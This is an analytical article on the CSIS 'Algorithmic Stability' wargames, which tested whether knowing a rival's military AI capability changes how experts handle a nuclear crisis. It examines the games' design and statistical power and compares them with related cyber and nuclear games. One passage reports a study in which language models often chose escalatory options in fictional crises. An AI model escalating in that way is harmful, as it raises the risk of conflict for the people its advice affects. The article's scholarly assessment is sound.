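# "Algorithmic Stability": the CSIS wargames on AI, deterrence and escalation

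## The question the report set out to test

*Algorithmic Stability: How AI Could Shape the Future of Deterrence* is a report on two wargames that tested whether people handle a crisis differently when they know how far a nuclear-armed rival relies on AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published it on 10 June 2024 in its On Future War series. Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose M. Macias III of the CSIS Futures Lab wrote it. The lab had run the games in early 2023 with 29 players, all with long careers in national security.

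The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, paid for the work together with the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation. The lab itself mixes forecasting, AI models and wargames, and its wider list of backers on CSIS's *Futures Lab* page includes Lockheed Martin, General Atomics and Scale AI, whose language-model platform the lab uses in its research. (In machine learning theory "algorithmic stability" has an unrelated meaning: how little a learning algorithm's output changes when someone alters one of its training examples.)

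### Deterrence and the words around it

Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by convincing it that it would lose more than it would gain. Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped much of Cold War nuclear strategy, treated it as a form of bargaining. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) sets out what a threat needs to work on Schelling's account. The rival has to understand the threat, care about what it stands to lose, and believe that the other side would carry the threat out. It also needs reassurance that it won't be punished if it holds back, because otherwise it has no reason to do so.

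Deterrence depends on how likely a state thinks its rival is to fight. Suppose a state is considering seizing an island. It gains 10 if nobody fights for the island and loses 30 if the defender fights. If the chance of a fight is *q*, the expected value of attacking is 10(1 − *q*) − 30*q*, or 10 − 40*q*, so the state should not attack if it thinks *q* is above one quarter. If the true chance is one half but the state estimates one in five, it will attack and face an even chance of a war that an accurate estimate would have led it to avoid. "Algorithmic Stability" starts from the premise that the less each side knows about the other's capabilities and resolve, the harder restraint becomes.

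Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear rivals deter each other and neither has a reason to strike first or escalate to nuclear use. It depends on second-strike capability, meaning forces that would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate, such as missile submarines at sea or launchers carried on trucks. War is still possible under strategic stability, but it should only happen if somebody deliberately chooses it (Horowitz, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*).

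Strategists describe the steps from a dispute to nuclear war as an escalation ladder. Near the bottom, a state lodges a protest or moves some warships. Higher up, it fires cruise missiles at an airfield, and higher still, at the radars that would warn of a nuclear attack. Nuclear strikes on military targets come next, followed by strikes on cities. States can escalate deliberately, accidentally through a malfunction or an unauthorised act, or inadvertently, when a deliberate act looks more threatening to the other side than intended. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer draw these distinctions in a June 2025 paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, and give an example of how inadvertent escalation could easily start. American early-warning satellites watch for both conventional and nuclear attacks, so an enemy who disables one to win a conventional battle may seem to be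 attacking the nuclear deterrent.

A security dilemma arises when one state's effort to make itself safer leaves its rival feeling less safe. For example, a government that fears a surprise attack sends surveillance aircraft towards a border, and to its rival the aircraft appear to be picking out targets. New technology makes the dilemma worse when nobody can tell whether it favours attack or defence.

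A battle network is the linked system through which a military senses, processes, communicates, decides and strikes. The wargames divide it into five parts, following Todd Harrison's *Battle Networks and the Future Force* (CSIS, 2021).

| Layer | What happens there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Collects data on the battlefield | A radar satellite follows vehicles on the ground |
| Communicating | Carries data and orders | A U-2 aircraft relays data between F-22 and F-35 fighters, which cannot exchange it directly |
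| Processing | Turns raw data into something usable | Software counts the ships in a satellite image |
| Decision | Settles on an action | A pilot fires at a distant aircraft that the cockpit computer has identified as hostile |
| Effects | Carries the action out | A missile, jamming or a cyberattack |

AI can be used in any of these layers. Harrison noted that the decision layer is often the slowest, and that for some close-in air and missile defences it may not be feasible to wait for a person. "Algorithmic Stability" uses "AI/ML" to mean artificial intelligence and machine learning used across a state's military, intelligence and foreign policy bodies, which covers far more than the computer control of nuclear launch that people tend to imagine.

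### Why AI might make a crisis worse, and why it might not

Most of the writing that Jensen, Atalan and Macias surveyed was worried, and it was worried about several different things.

Speed is the best-known risk. If both sides automate detection and response, each system reacts to the other, and a skirmish can escalate before leaders can intervene. Writers call this a "flash war", like the flash crashes that trading programs have caused in stock markets. Horowitz describes a slower version that seems at least as plausible. Before any crisis begins, a government that expects to lose a conventional war very quickly may adopt a policy of launching on warning of an attack, or give field commanders launch authority in advance.

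Another worry is that people will follow bad advice from AI. Nobody has a large dataset of nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train a warning system on simulated ones. The system may fail in conditions they never simulated, and its users may be unable to tell why it raised an alarm. People often accept a machine's output anyway, a tendency called automation bias. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was a famous exception. In 1983 his computers showed American missiles on the way, and he correctly reported a malfunction. A future officer who trusted the computers more might not do the same.

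AI also makes the balance of power harder to judge. States can count a rival's silos and ships by satellite, but they can't see how good its software is or how much of its staff work depends on it. A state that suspects it is falling behind may prefer to act before the gap widens, and one that believes itself ahead may take unwise risks. AI can also misread signals. If one state moves a fleet as a warning and the other side's software classifies the move as preparation for an attack, the signal has the opposite of its intended effect. A state's own autonomous weapons may also act so quickly that they undercut the restraint its diplomats are promising.

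"Algorithmic Stability" favours a different line of reasoning, in which deterrence breaks down when states misjudge each other. Battle networks turn data into judgements about what the other side has and what it is doing, and algorithms let them process more data. To the extent that algorithms reduce uncertainty, they should therefore support deterrence. The report doesn't promise a clear view of the battlefield, and compares the algorithms' role to weather forecasting, which tells people something about the fog but doesn't clear it.

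Others accept parts of this. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in the *Introduction* to a journal roundtable whose contributors are mostly pessimistic, concede that AI could help leaders distinguish real signals from noise. Horowitz adds that detecting a launch faster could give a leader a few more minutes to think. Militaries also have strong motives for caution, since they want weapons that work and leaders don't like having their options limited.

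The weak point in the information argument is that the effect on stability depends on which facts become clearer. In the island example, if the rival overestimates the defender, guessing one half when the truth is one in ten, better information causes the attack. Bluffs depend on uncertainty, and so do second-strike forces, which deter because the enemy can't find them all. An algorithm that located every submarine would reduce uncertainty and destroy stability. "Algorithmic Stability" itself observes that a state which processes more information is likelier to spot windows of opportunity, and those windows are dangerous for the other side. Lonergan cites a case for optimism that runs the other way, Edward Geist's view that AI may help deception more than detection and that nuclear deterrence may hold for that reason.

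### What each argument predicts for the game

*Algorithmic Stability* argues that the pessimists gave too little credit to the calming effect of information. It also argues that nobody had tested the claims that AI destabilises, which rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and wargames run to gain perspective rather than to evaluate a strategy. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare*, a journal article on AI and nuclear risk, is one example of such work and makes its case with fictional scenarios. Scenarios are useful for finding out what could go wrong, but they can't show how often it would.

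CSIS therefore designed its wargame as an experiment in which one group of players knew the rival's AI/ML capability and another had to guess at it. "Algorithmic Stability" spells out what the pessimists should expect. If AI is inherently prone to escalation, the two groups should make significantly different choices, and if it sets off a security dilemma, players should choose more severe options. The report leaves its own side's prediction mostly implicit. Presumably, players who know the rival's capability should show more restraint, and both groups should use whatever information they can get to slow the crisis down.

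These predictions don't separate the two arguments very well. A pessimist who thinks hidden capabilities feed the security dilemma would expect harsher choices from the group that has to guess, and so would an optimist who thinks knowledge calms people. If the presence of AI made everyone more aggressive by the same amount, the comparison would not show it, because both groups faced a rival with AI. The game also hardly tests the worries about speed and bad advice, since the groups differed only in their intelligence estimate of the other side. It could test only whether not knowing a rival's AI capabilities changes what experienced people do. That is still worth finding out, and the scenario literature had not tried it.

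### Where the argument stands now

Evidence has remained scarce since the report. Horowitz, who helped to run emerging-capabilities policy at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, wrote in 2026 that there are logical arguments for either side but no data to decide between them. He proposes looking at how secure states feel. The more confident a government is that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, the less reason it has to gamble on risky automation.

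The SIPRI paper makes the case for concern by looking at AI outside nuclear systems. Chernavskikh and Palayer describe two ways it could raise nuclear risk. Decision-support software can sway a leader's judgement through its layout and phrasing, even when it recommends nothing. Autonomous reconnaissance and precision weapons could help find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, which might tempt that rival to use them early. Chernavskikh and Palayer think large and varied arsenals will probably stay survivable in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more exposed. States that keep missiles ready to launch within minutes have less room for error than states that store their warheads apart from their missiles.

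The paper's strongest point against the information argument is that AI is good at puzzles, where the pieces exist and need to be fitted together, but much worse at mysteries, such as what a rival intends or how much pain it will accept. Deterrence involves both, and in the island example *q* is mostly a mystery. An algorithm might count the defender's ships perfectly and still be little help in predicting whether the defender would fight. The paper relies mainly on reasoning and precedent. It does cite an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which language models often chose escalatory options in fictional crises, but in the CSIS games people made the choices. The Carnegie Corporation funded this paper too, so the foundation has funded work on both sides.

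Lonergan, writing in November 2025, is more sceptical of the hype than of the danger. Lonergan's example of hype is the idea that a rival's approach to superintelligence might open a window for a disarming preventive strike. Military AI and deterrence both take many forms, so Lonergan expects no uniform effect and shows how each property of the technology can help or harm deterrence. Autonomy and speed can make a threat more credible, but they also weaken reassurance, because a rival has less reason to comply if it thinks the punishment can't be called off. Better prediction would help deterrence if the algorithms are reliable and their data reasonably free of bias. That condition is the main assumption behind the information argument, and the 2024 report passes over it rather quickly. Lonergan isn't an entirely separate voice, having later written CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (January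 2026) with Jensen.

Meanwhile, armed forces have been adopting AI. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is giving AI for nuclear operations lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They also report that it used AI to support analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. The first kind of AI to arrive has been the kind the players had to imagine in 2023, used throughout the staff work around a crisis.

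## How the crisis game was built

Players made decisions for Green State, a fictional nuclear power with a small treaty ally called Orange State. Orange had a maritime territorial dispute with Purple State, Green's rival, which also had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. Green's standing policy was to deter Purple from acting against Orange while limiting the risk of a wider war, and those aims conflict once Purple starts shooting. CSIS included a territorial dispute, an enduring rivalry and an alliance because crises with these features tend to escalate.

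The lab assigned players at random to two groups, which went to separate rooms with a facilitator. Everyone received a packet describing the crisis, the military balance and Green's objectives. The packets differed only in their intelligence estimate of Purple's AI/ML. The known group (Treatment A) learned how it compared with Green's. The unknown group (Treatment B) knew that Purple used AI/ML but not how Purple had built it into its decision-making. Random assignment should prevent other systematic differences between the groups, such as in caution or career background, although with only 29 people they could still differ by chance.

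### Three rounds

In the first round, Purple and Orange were in a crisis but nobody had fired. Each player picked three of 24 flexible deterrent options, which are prepared steps meant to calm or deter before fighting starts. There were six options in each of four categories: diplomatic, informational, military and economic. The lab graded the options in each category from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were, so that it could compare how much pressure the two groups applied as well as what kind.

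The second round opened with Purple firing about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Orange shot down half of them. The rest damaged a frigate, blew up an ammunition depot and killed as many as 20 Orange personnel and four Green military advisers, so Green had deaths of its own to respond to. Both countries also suffered jamming, loss of GPS and cyber intrusions. Purple called the strike limited and threatened broader attacks if anyone responded.

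Players now recommended a flexible response option, a prepared military reply for use once fighting has started. They also chose which of the five layers of Purple's battle network it should affect.

In the third round, Purple attacked across the whole theatre. It hit Orange's main bases and tried to kill its leaders. Orange lost over 30 percent of its combat power and half of its water, energy and telecommunications infrastructure. Purple also struck Green directly, hitting the airfields that held most of its bombers and strike aircraft, the ports that supported its submarines, its intelligence satellites and its major early-warning radars. Green lost a tenth of its air and naval forces. The damage to the radars was arguably worse, since Green could no longer be sure of detecting an incoming nuclear attack. Purple threatened to widen the war, possibly with nuclear weapons, if Green struck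 again. Players then chose another response and another layer.

They also rated how likely their own response was to trigger nuclear escalation, on this scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No risk |
| 2 | Limited conventional confrontation |
| 3 | Conventional strikes to degrade nuclear forces and their support |
| 4 | Limited nuclear attack |
| 5 | Large nuclear attack on those forces |
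| 6 | Large nuclear attack on civilian targets |

This measure is awkward because players had to express a likelihood by choosing an outcome. Suppose a player thinks a missile strike has a 60 percent chance of provoking conventional attacks on Green's nuclear forces and a 5 percent chance of provoking a limited nuclear attack. The player could answer 3, for the most likely result, or 4, for the worst one worth worrying about. Two players who agree on the odds can therefore give different ratings.

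### What the design gained and what it cost

Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *Wargames as Data*, describe a "wargamer's trilemma". Designers want a game that is useful for analysis, faithful to the real world and engaging to play, but more of one usually means less of another. They place an earlier cyber game by Jensen and the political scientist Brandon Valeriano towards the analytical end. The AI game builds on the cyber game and belongs in roughly the same place.

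Invented countries make it harder for players to act out what they already believe about China or Russia, but players may still associate them with real ones. In SIGNAL, a nuclear wargame that Reddie and colleagues worked on, players treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although the map didn't label them that way. An American official who reads about a treaty ally in a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival will probably think of China. Both groups would do so, which needn't bias the comparison between them but could weaken it, because players in the unknown group may have filled the gap in their packets with whatever they knew about Chinese AI.

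CSIS scripted all of Purple's moves in advance and didn't tell the players. Wargamers call this a 1.5-sided game. Every player meets the same provocations, so Purple's behaviour can't explain differences in how the groups respond. Other games use similar formats, including Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*, a Hoover Institution series in which the designers also fix the outcomes of moves.

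The drawback is that the players' choices don't affect what happens next. Someone who offers three conciliatory steps in the first round faces the same missiles in the second as someone who makes three threats. By the third round, a thoughtful player might decide that conciliation doesn't work on Purple, but that lesson comes entirely from the script. CSIS says the format keeps the interactive complexity of a two-sided game, which seems generous, since it keeps the uncertainty but Purple never reacts to anything. Reddie and colleagues add that players may care less when their actions have no consequences.

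Fixed menus make answers easy to count, and they are fairly realistic, since American planners prepare flexible deterrent options ahead of time. A longer menu gives players more freedom but requires a larger sample, while a very short one can bore them. Even 24 options allow 2,024 different sets of three, far too many to compare individually, so the lab had to work with broad categories and grades.

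The menu also makes certain answers more likely. Players had to choose three options, even if they only wanted to send one private message and wait. Three options picked at random would include more than one instrument of power about 96 percent of the time, so a mixed package is weak evidence of a deliberately mixed strategy.

The last big choice was to use only people with at least ten years of national security experience. They can understand a dense briefing, and their habits are presumably closer to those of the people who would handle a real crisis. They are also scarce, so samples are small. CSIS concedes that experts "may not see change", and it wants later games to include the general public and more players from outside the United States.

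In a chapter of *Forging Wargamers*, a book on wargaming education, Valeriano and Jensen had already discussed whether to run a single large game with experienced players or many repetitions that mix experts and novices. Their case for treating wargames as experiments relied on repetition, because larger samples are more likely to reveal a central tendency. The AI game has the randomisation they recommended but not the large sample. Larger games are possible, since *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used 580 players to study how cyber technology affects nuclear stability.

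Some wargamers would object to the statistics at any sample size, because they see wargaming as an art and each game as unrepeatable. Appleget and Burks, who teach wargaming at the Naval Postgraduate School and also wrote for the book, take a milder position. They recommend computer simulations for producing numbers and say wargames produce "largely qualitative results", in which case the players' discussion in the two rooms may have been the most valuable result.

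### The treatment was knowledge

CSIS reports as its main finding that "varying levels of AI/ML capabilities" had no observable effect on strategy. That wording overstates the contrast, since only the players' knowledge of Purple's AI varied.

Even that comparison may not isolate the effect of uncertainty. At one point CSIS describes the capabilities in the known condition as "known and balanced", so players in that group were told something fairly reassuring. If players in the unknown group assumed that Purple was ahead, any difference between the groups could come mostly from a fear of being behind. Separating that fear from uncertainty would take at least four groups: one told that Purple is equal, one that it is ahead, one that it is behind, and one told nothing. The lab calls for more treatments, including a rival with no AI/ML and one with more.

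Early on, "Algorithmic Stability" asks how humans and machines will interact during a crisis between nuclear powers. But the players made their choices by reading packets and talking to each other, and the lab's description of the game doesn't mention an AI adviser. No software summarised the intelligence for them, ranked their options or raised a false alarm, so the game couldn't reveal automation bias. It tested AI decision support only indirectly, by having players imagine Purple using it.

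In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) came closer to varying the technology itself. They divided 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia into 48 teams and gave them a crisis set in the Taiwan Strait in 2026. Many small Chinese maritime militia vessels were near an American carrier group. The teams advised the president, whose priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation with China.

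The Americans had a new AI-enabled weapon. Some teams learned that it was highly accurate and others that it wasn't, and the researchers separately varied how well the crew had trained with it. In the first move, each team recommended rules for using the weapon. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams then planned a response to China, whose aim was randomly set to either escalating or keeping the status quo.

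China's posture had a statistically significant effect on what the human teams chose, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. This fits the idea that experienced people pay more attention to what a rival does than to the quality of anybody's AI, and it comes from a game with real countries and many more players. But the 48 teams were spread over four combinations of accuracy and training, with only about a dozen in each, so the game could easily have missed a modest effect. Lamparth and colleagues ran the game mainly to compare people with language models. Its AI was a weapon rather than an adviser, and the human teams received no machine advice either.

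### Corcyra and the earlier games

CSIS says it adapted its game from Corcyra, an earlier tabletop exercise on competition and cyber escalation. Jensen and Valeriano almost certainly based their cyber experiments on the same game. *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Atlantic Council, 2019) reports a version of these experiments in which the polling firm YouGov presented 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel with a crisis between two fictional states, Green and Purple. The researchers varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents could reply with cyber operations. Escalation was the least popular posture in all three countries, chosen by as few as 5.5 percent of respondents in Israel and as many as 15.8 percent in Russia. Jensen and Valeriano concluded that cyber operations offer states an "offramp" from a crisis.

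The AI game most closely resembles the live version described in *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* (2022), a chapter by Valeriano and Jensen. That version had 400 participants, just over half of them students. As in the AI game, players chose three options from four instruments of power with six grades each. In half of the conditions, every option also had a cyber equivalent, for a total of 48 options.

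The treatment in the AI game was probably much weaker than the cyber treatment. *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024), the journal version of the cyber work, reports that players with cyber options used them in place of more escalatory conventional ones. The intelligence estimate in the AI game gave players information about Purple's software but no new options to use as substitutes.

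The lab used a different game for its Ukraine simulations of March 2022. For CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, which opened the On Future War series, more than 60 experienced players played as NATO and Russia. They picked options from a menu and scored each from 1 to 10 for expected benefit and for escalation risk. The AI game also had experienced players, three rounds and flexible options, but its fictional states and single playable side came from the cyber work.

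In the Ukraine game, the average risk that NATO teams saw in their own choices rose from 4.1 to 5.8 after a scripted missile strike on a supply hub in Poland, while the expected benefit barely changed. The report acknowledges that "a degree of escalation is built into the game" because one incident follows another. The same is true of the AI game, where players' choices could become harsher between rounds simply because Purple's attacks did.

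### An objection to the cyber work

*What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?* (Fischerkeller, 2021) argued that the 2019 research couldn't support its claims about de-escalation. Fischerkeller wrote it for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government. The Atlantic Council published another version, *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?*, in January 2022, so the two papers count as one objection.

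According to Fischerkeller's reconstruction of the experiment, participants said whether they wanted to de-escalate, respond proportionally or escalate, and then saw options that the researchers had already sorted into those categories. People who wanted to de-escalate tended to pick the cyber options labelled as de-escalatory. Their choices show what they preferred, but not whether those options would have reduced tensions. That depends on how the rival would have interpreted them, which nobody measured. Jensen and Valeriano had themselves written that this question remained open.

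Fischerkeller says participants stated their posture before they saw any options, which raises a further problem for the 2022 chapter. Among participants who faced no cyber attack, 57 of the 100 with cyber options initially wanted to de-escalate, compared with 28 of the 100 without them. Valeriano and Jensen link this difference to the options. If Fischerkeller is right about the order, the options could not explain the difference unless participants had already learned about them from their packets.

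Fischerkeller also points to six crisis games that the Naval War College ran from 2011 to 2016 with 150 to 200 officials and experts. In five of them, players launched cyber attacks only after conventional strikes, and many feared that cyber attacks could lead to nuclear war.

The objection applies to part of the AI game. The design can support what CSIS reports about whether the two groups chose similar or different options. It can't show whether those choices would have made the crisis better or worse, because the lab graded the options itself, the nuclear-risk ratings are players' guesses about a rival that never reacts, and Purple escalates whatever anyone does. A player might send surveillance aircraft purely as a precaution, but nobody was playing Purple, so nobody could mistake them for the start of an attack. The design therefore doesn't support the lab's closing judgement that AI/ML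 is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. A cheap improvement would be to recruit a second set of players as Purple, show them the same 24 options and ask how threatening each one looks.

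## What the players did, and how much 29 players can show

Players who knew about Purple's AI behaved much like those who didn't. CSIS reports six comparisons between the two groups, and only one showed a statistically significant difference, meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 5 percent of the time.

| Round | What CSIS compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mix of diplomatic, informational, military and economic options | No significant difference |
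| 1 | Average severity of the options | No significant difference |
| 2 and 3 | Layer of Purple's battle network to target | No significant difference |
| 2 | Perceived nuclear risk | No significant difference; both groups expected limited conventional retaliation |
| 3 | Perceived nuclear risk | No significant difference; both groups expected conventional strikes on Green's nuclear forces |
| 3 | Military response | Significant difference; the unknown group was more aggressive |

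### Before the shooting

CSIS says that in the first round no player in either group relied on a single instrument of power, but also that over 60 percent of players in each group used several. The statements are consistent only if the 60 percent figure counts something narrower, perhaps players who chose each of their three options from a different instrument. A player choosing at random would do that 43 percent of the time, so even on this reading the preference for variety was modest.

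Players in the known group disagreed about whether Purple was hostile, but agreed that it was objecting to Green's activities in the region. They talked more about Purple's leaders than about its software. They wanted to reach those leaders through diplomats and move more surveillance into the area to detect any deployment early. They couldn't agree whether to call for calm in public or warn Purple's elites in private.

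AI came up when the players considered how Purple's automated warning systems would interpret the extra surveillance. They thought the risk was tolerable, partly because diplomats could correct a misreading. CSIS supports their judgment by arguing that surveillance deployments are common and wars are rare, so a system trained on past data should treat a new deployment as routine.

This argument is weaker in a crisis. Suppose a surge in surveillance is ten times as likely before a war as at other times. If the chance of war was 1 in 1,000, the surge raises it to about 1 percent. If the two countries were already in a standoff and the chance was 1 in 20, the same surge raises it to about a third. Developers who train a warning system on simulated attacks also choose how common attacks are in the data.

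The unknown group reached similar conclusions but was more anxious. Its players wanted more diplomatic contact and thought the crisis would be more stable if each side understood the other's AI. They suggested third-party mediation and moving ships and aircraft away from Purple. They also wanted more surveillance to find out whether Purple was using AI that might misread them. Some warned that Purple might then deploy its own forces to avoid appearing to fall behind.

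CSIS counts these discussions as evidence against the idea that AI triggers a security dilemma, since players looked for ways out and didn't choose harsher options. But the players in the unknown group were describing a security dilemma. They couldn't tell how Purple's software would react, so they sent in sensors they thought might alarm it. They saw the problem, which is encouraging, but they accepted the risk.

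### What to hit

After Purple fired, players had to choose which layer of its battle network to attack. The known group tended to choose the processing and decision layers. Its players saw attacking the decision layer as a way to slow the crisis, giving people time to respond and making it harder for Purple to retaliate at machine speed. Some suggested non-explosive attacks, such as feeding false data to the software that helped Purple's leaders analyse the crisis.

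The players were warier of the processing layer than their choices suggest. That layer consists largely of data centres, which often share sites with power and telecommunications infrastructure. A strike could kill civilians and look like the start of attacks on Purple's society. Spoofing the decision software avoids that danger, but leaders working from a false picture may not recognise an offer to stop.

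The unknown group preferred to hit Purple's weapons. Even without knowing how Purple made decisions, Green could destroy some of what Purple would use to retaliate. The group discussed cyberattacks but wanted a physical strike, because it would be quick and visible and they could keep it proportionate. In the earlier cyber games, by contrast, players used cyber options as substitutes for conventional force. Some players in the unknown group also worried that attacking the communication layer would cut the algorithm off from new data, so it would keep giving advice based on old data, and a bad algorithm would get worse.

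These reasons are sensible and consistent with each other. A player who knows something about how the rival makes decisions can try to influence those decisions, while a player who doesn't is left with targets that can be counted. However, the difference in targeting was not statistically significant, so the evidence for this pattern is mainly what people said during the games.

### "Escalate to de-escalate"

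By the third round everybody agreed that Green and Purple were at war. The known group chose limited strikes on Purple's military. Its players talked about signalling to Purple's algorithms as well as its leaders, and about leaving a way out. The unknown group chose a heavier conventional response. Its players argued for "escalating to de-escalate", or hitting hard enough to persuade the other side to stop. Western analysts have often used the phrase for a supposed Russian doctrine of limited nuclear strikes, but these players applied it to conventional force. CSIS says they meant the extra force to make up for what they didn't know.

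A player who doesn't know how Purple's systems will react to a heavy strike might just as reasonably hold back as strike hard. The argument for striking hard depends on Purple seeing the strike as a reason to stop, and the unknown group couldn't judge whether it would.

The risk ratings are puzzling because the known group chose the milder response but expressed more concern about a limited nuclear strike. The unknown group responded more forcefully but did not rate the nuclear risk significantly higher. Perhaps worry made the known group careful, or perhaps the unknown group underestimated the danger of its response. The ratings can't establish which explanation is right, partly because the script had already reached the level of escalation that players typically predicted. Both groups' typical answer in this round was conventional strikes on Green's nuclear forces and their support, but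 Purple had just hit Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases, so players were predicting more of the same.

CSIS suggests the finding may point to a new form of inadvertent escalation, in which a state tests its rival's capabilities to reduce its own uncertainty. That would be an important discovery if real.

### The mild signals and the middling ones

CSIS also found that, in the first round, the known group chose more options at the mildest grade, mostly diplomacy and intelligence, than the unknown group did (10 against 4). The unknown group chose more at grade 3, the middle of the scale, with 23 (60 percent of its choices) against the known group's 14 (36 percent). CSIS interprets this to mean that players who knew about Purple's AI trusted it to pick up weak signals, while the others probed with stronger ones.

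The calculations from here on are not CSIS's. If 14 choices are 36 percent of the known group's total, that group made about 39 choices. The unknown group made about 38. At three choices per player, that is about 13 players in each group, or 26 in all, but CSIS reports 29. A few players may have missed the round or left their forms incomplete.

If every choice was independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one at grade 3 about 3 times in 100 (*z* ≈ 2.2, *p* ≈ 0.03). The evidence for a gap at the mildest grade is weaker (*p* ≈ 0.09).

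The *p*-value of 0.03 overstates the evidence, because the choices weren't independent. Each player made three choices, and a cautious player would probably be cautious more than once. Players also talked to each other before choosing. Suppose each group was split between two rooms, one in each of the two exercises, with about 19 choices to a room. Half an hour of discussion could easily create a correlation of 0.05 between choices made in the same room. That would nearly double the variance, reducing *z* to about 1.6 and raising *p* to about 0.12.

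The theory also gives no reason to single out grade 3 from the six grades. Anyone who looks through six grades for the biggest gap will usually find one that looks meaningful. A simple correction for testing all six would require a *p*-value below about 0.008.

The contrast also has little effect on average severity. Outside grades 1 and 3, the known group made about 15 choices and the unknown group about 11. If those averaged grade 4 in both groups, the overall averages would be 2.9 and 3.1. The groups may have differed in style, with one mixing very mild steps with harsher ones and the other staying near the middle. But people who are unsure often choose the middle of a scale, which explains the numbers about as well as a strategy of probing does.

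### What a null result can bear

A null result is only informative if the experiment would probably have detected a difference that mattered. Statisticians call this probability power and usually aim for 80 percent. With groups of 14 and 15, the smallest true difference that a test would detect 80 percent of the time is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/14 + 1/15) ≈ 1.04 standard deviations.

Here 1.96 is the cutoff for significance at 5 percent, 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, and the square root accounts for group size. A difference of one standard deviation is large. If players' risk ratings typically varied by one point around their group's average, not knowing about Purple's AI would have to shift the average by a full point to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. That is roughly the difference between expecting a conventional skirmish and expecting attacks on Green's nuclear forces.

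If 30 percent of one group chose to target the decision layer, for example, the true share in the other group would have to be about 80 percent for a game with 29 players to be likely to detect the difference. Changes to a briefing packet rarely shift experts' choices that much.

Smaller effects would usually go unnoticed. If the true difference were half a standard deviation, which would matter a good deal in a nuclear crisis, the chance of detecting it would have been about 25 percent. To raise that chance to 80 percent, CSIS would have needed about 64 players in each group. Even if the two groups' averages had been identical, the data would still be compatible with a true difference of up to about three quarters of a standard deviation in either direction.

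So the five null results make it unlikely that knowing about a rival's AI completely changes how experts behave, at least in this game, but they can't show that it makes no difference. CSIS often writes as if they did. It says that the balance of AI capabilities "did not alter" how players approached the crisis, and it concludes from the first-round results that "AI/ML does not pose risks on its own". That conclusion doesn't follow, even setting aside the fact that every player faced a rival with AI. The Institute for Defense Analyses objected that the claims made from the cyber games were "extrapolations rather than direct findings", and that objection also applies here.

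### The one positive result

Small samples also make the third-round finding less reliable. If knowing about Purple's AI affected nothing, each test would still have a 5 percent chance of a false positive. With six independent tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. The actual tests involved the same players, so they weren't quite independent, which probably lowers the figure somewhat. Still, one significant result out of six would not be very surprising if there were no effect. The result would remain significant after a simple correction for six tests if its *p*-value was below about 0.008.

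Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they find. With 29 players, an estimate had to exceed roughly 0.75 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect was 0.5 standard deviations, any significant estimate would have been at least 50% too large.

The shared rooms may matter more than either of these. One confident player could have persuaded a whole room with a memorable slogan like "escalate to de-escalate", and the forms would then record that person's argument many times. If each exercise had one room for each group, and the people in a room mattered more than the packet, the unknown room would still have been the harsher one in both exercises a quarter of the time.

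The finding goes in the direction that the information argument predicts, and players gave a reason related to the treatment, saying they were hitting harder because they didn't understand Purple's systems. This gives it some weight, but it is probably best treated as a good hypothesis for a larger game. CSIS introduces the finding's implications with "suggests", but states flatly in its opening summary that intelligence gaps about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely once fighting has begun.

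CSIS acknowledges that the observations are limited and that age, gender or type of national security experience could have confounded the results. Random assignment doesn't rule that out in groups this small. If 10 of the 29 players were retired officers, for example, seven or more of them would end up in the same group about a quarter of the time.

### A larger game on certainty and doubt

Schneider and colleagues ran a game that is directly relevant to the third-round result. They asked whether uncertainty about a new technology makes states strike first or hold back, or whether the danger comes instead from states being too confident in what their technology can do.

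The technology in their game was hacking, aimed at nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that carry warnings to leaders and launch orders to the forces. Players formed teams of four to six and acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering a first nuclear strike.

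Some teams learned that they had an exploit that would probably let them hack the neighbour's command system and stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the neighbour had the same kind of exploit against them. Others learned both, or neither. The researchers deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful so that a null result would be informative, whereas CSIS's treatment was much subtler.

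| The team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | None |
| Neither | 28% | None |

Teams that knew they were vulnerable did not rush to strike first. Many of their players said the vulnerability made them more restrained, and one doubted whether their nuclear deterrent was real. Aggression was associated with having an exploit. In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams with only an exploit used it, often alongside air strikes or special forces raids on the neighbour's nuclear weapons.

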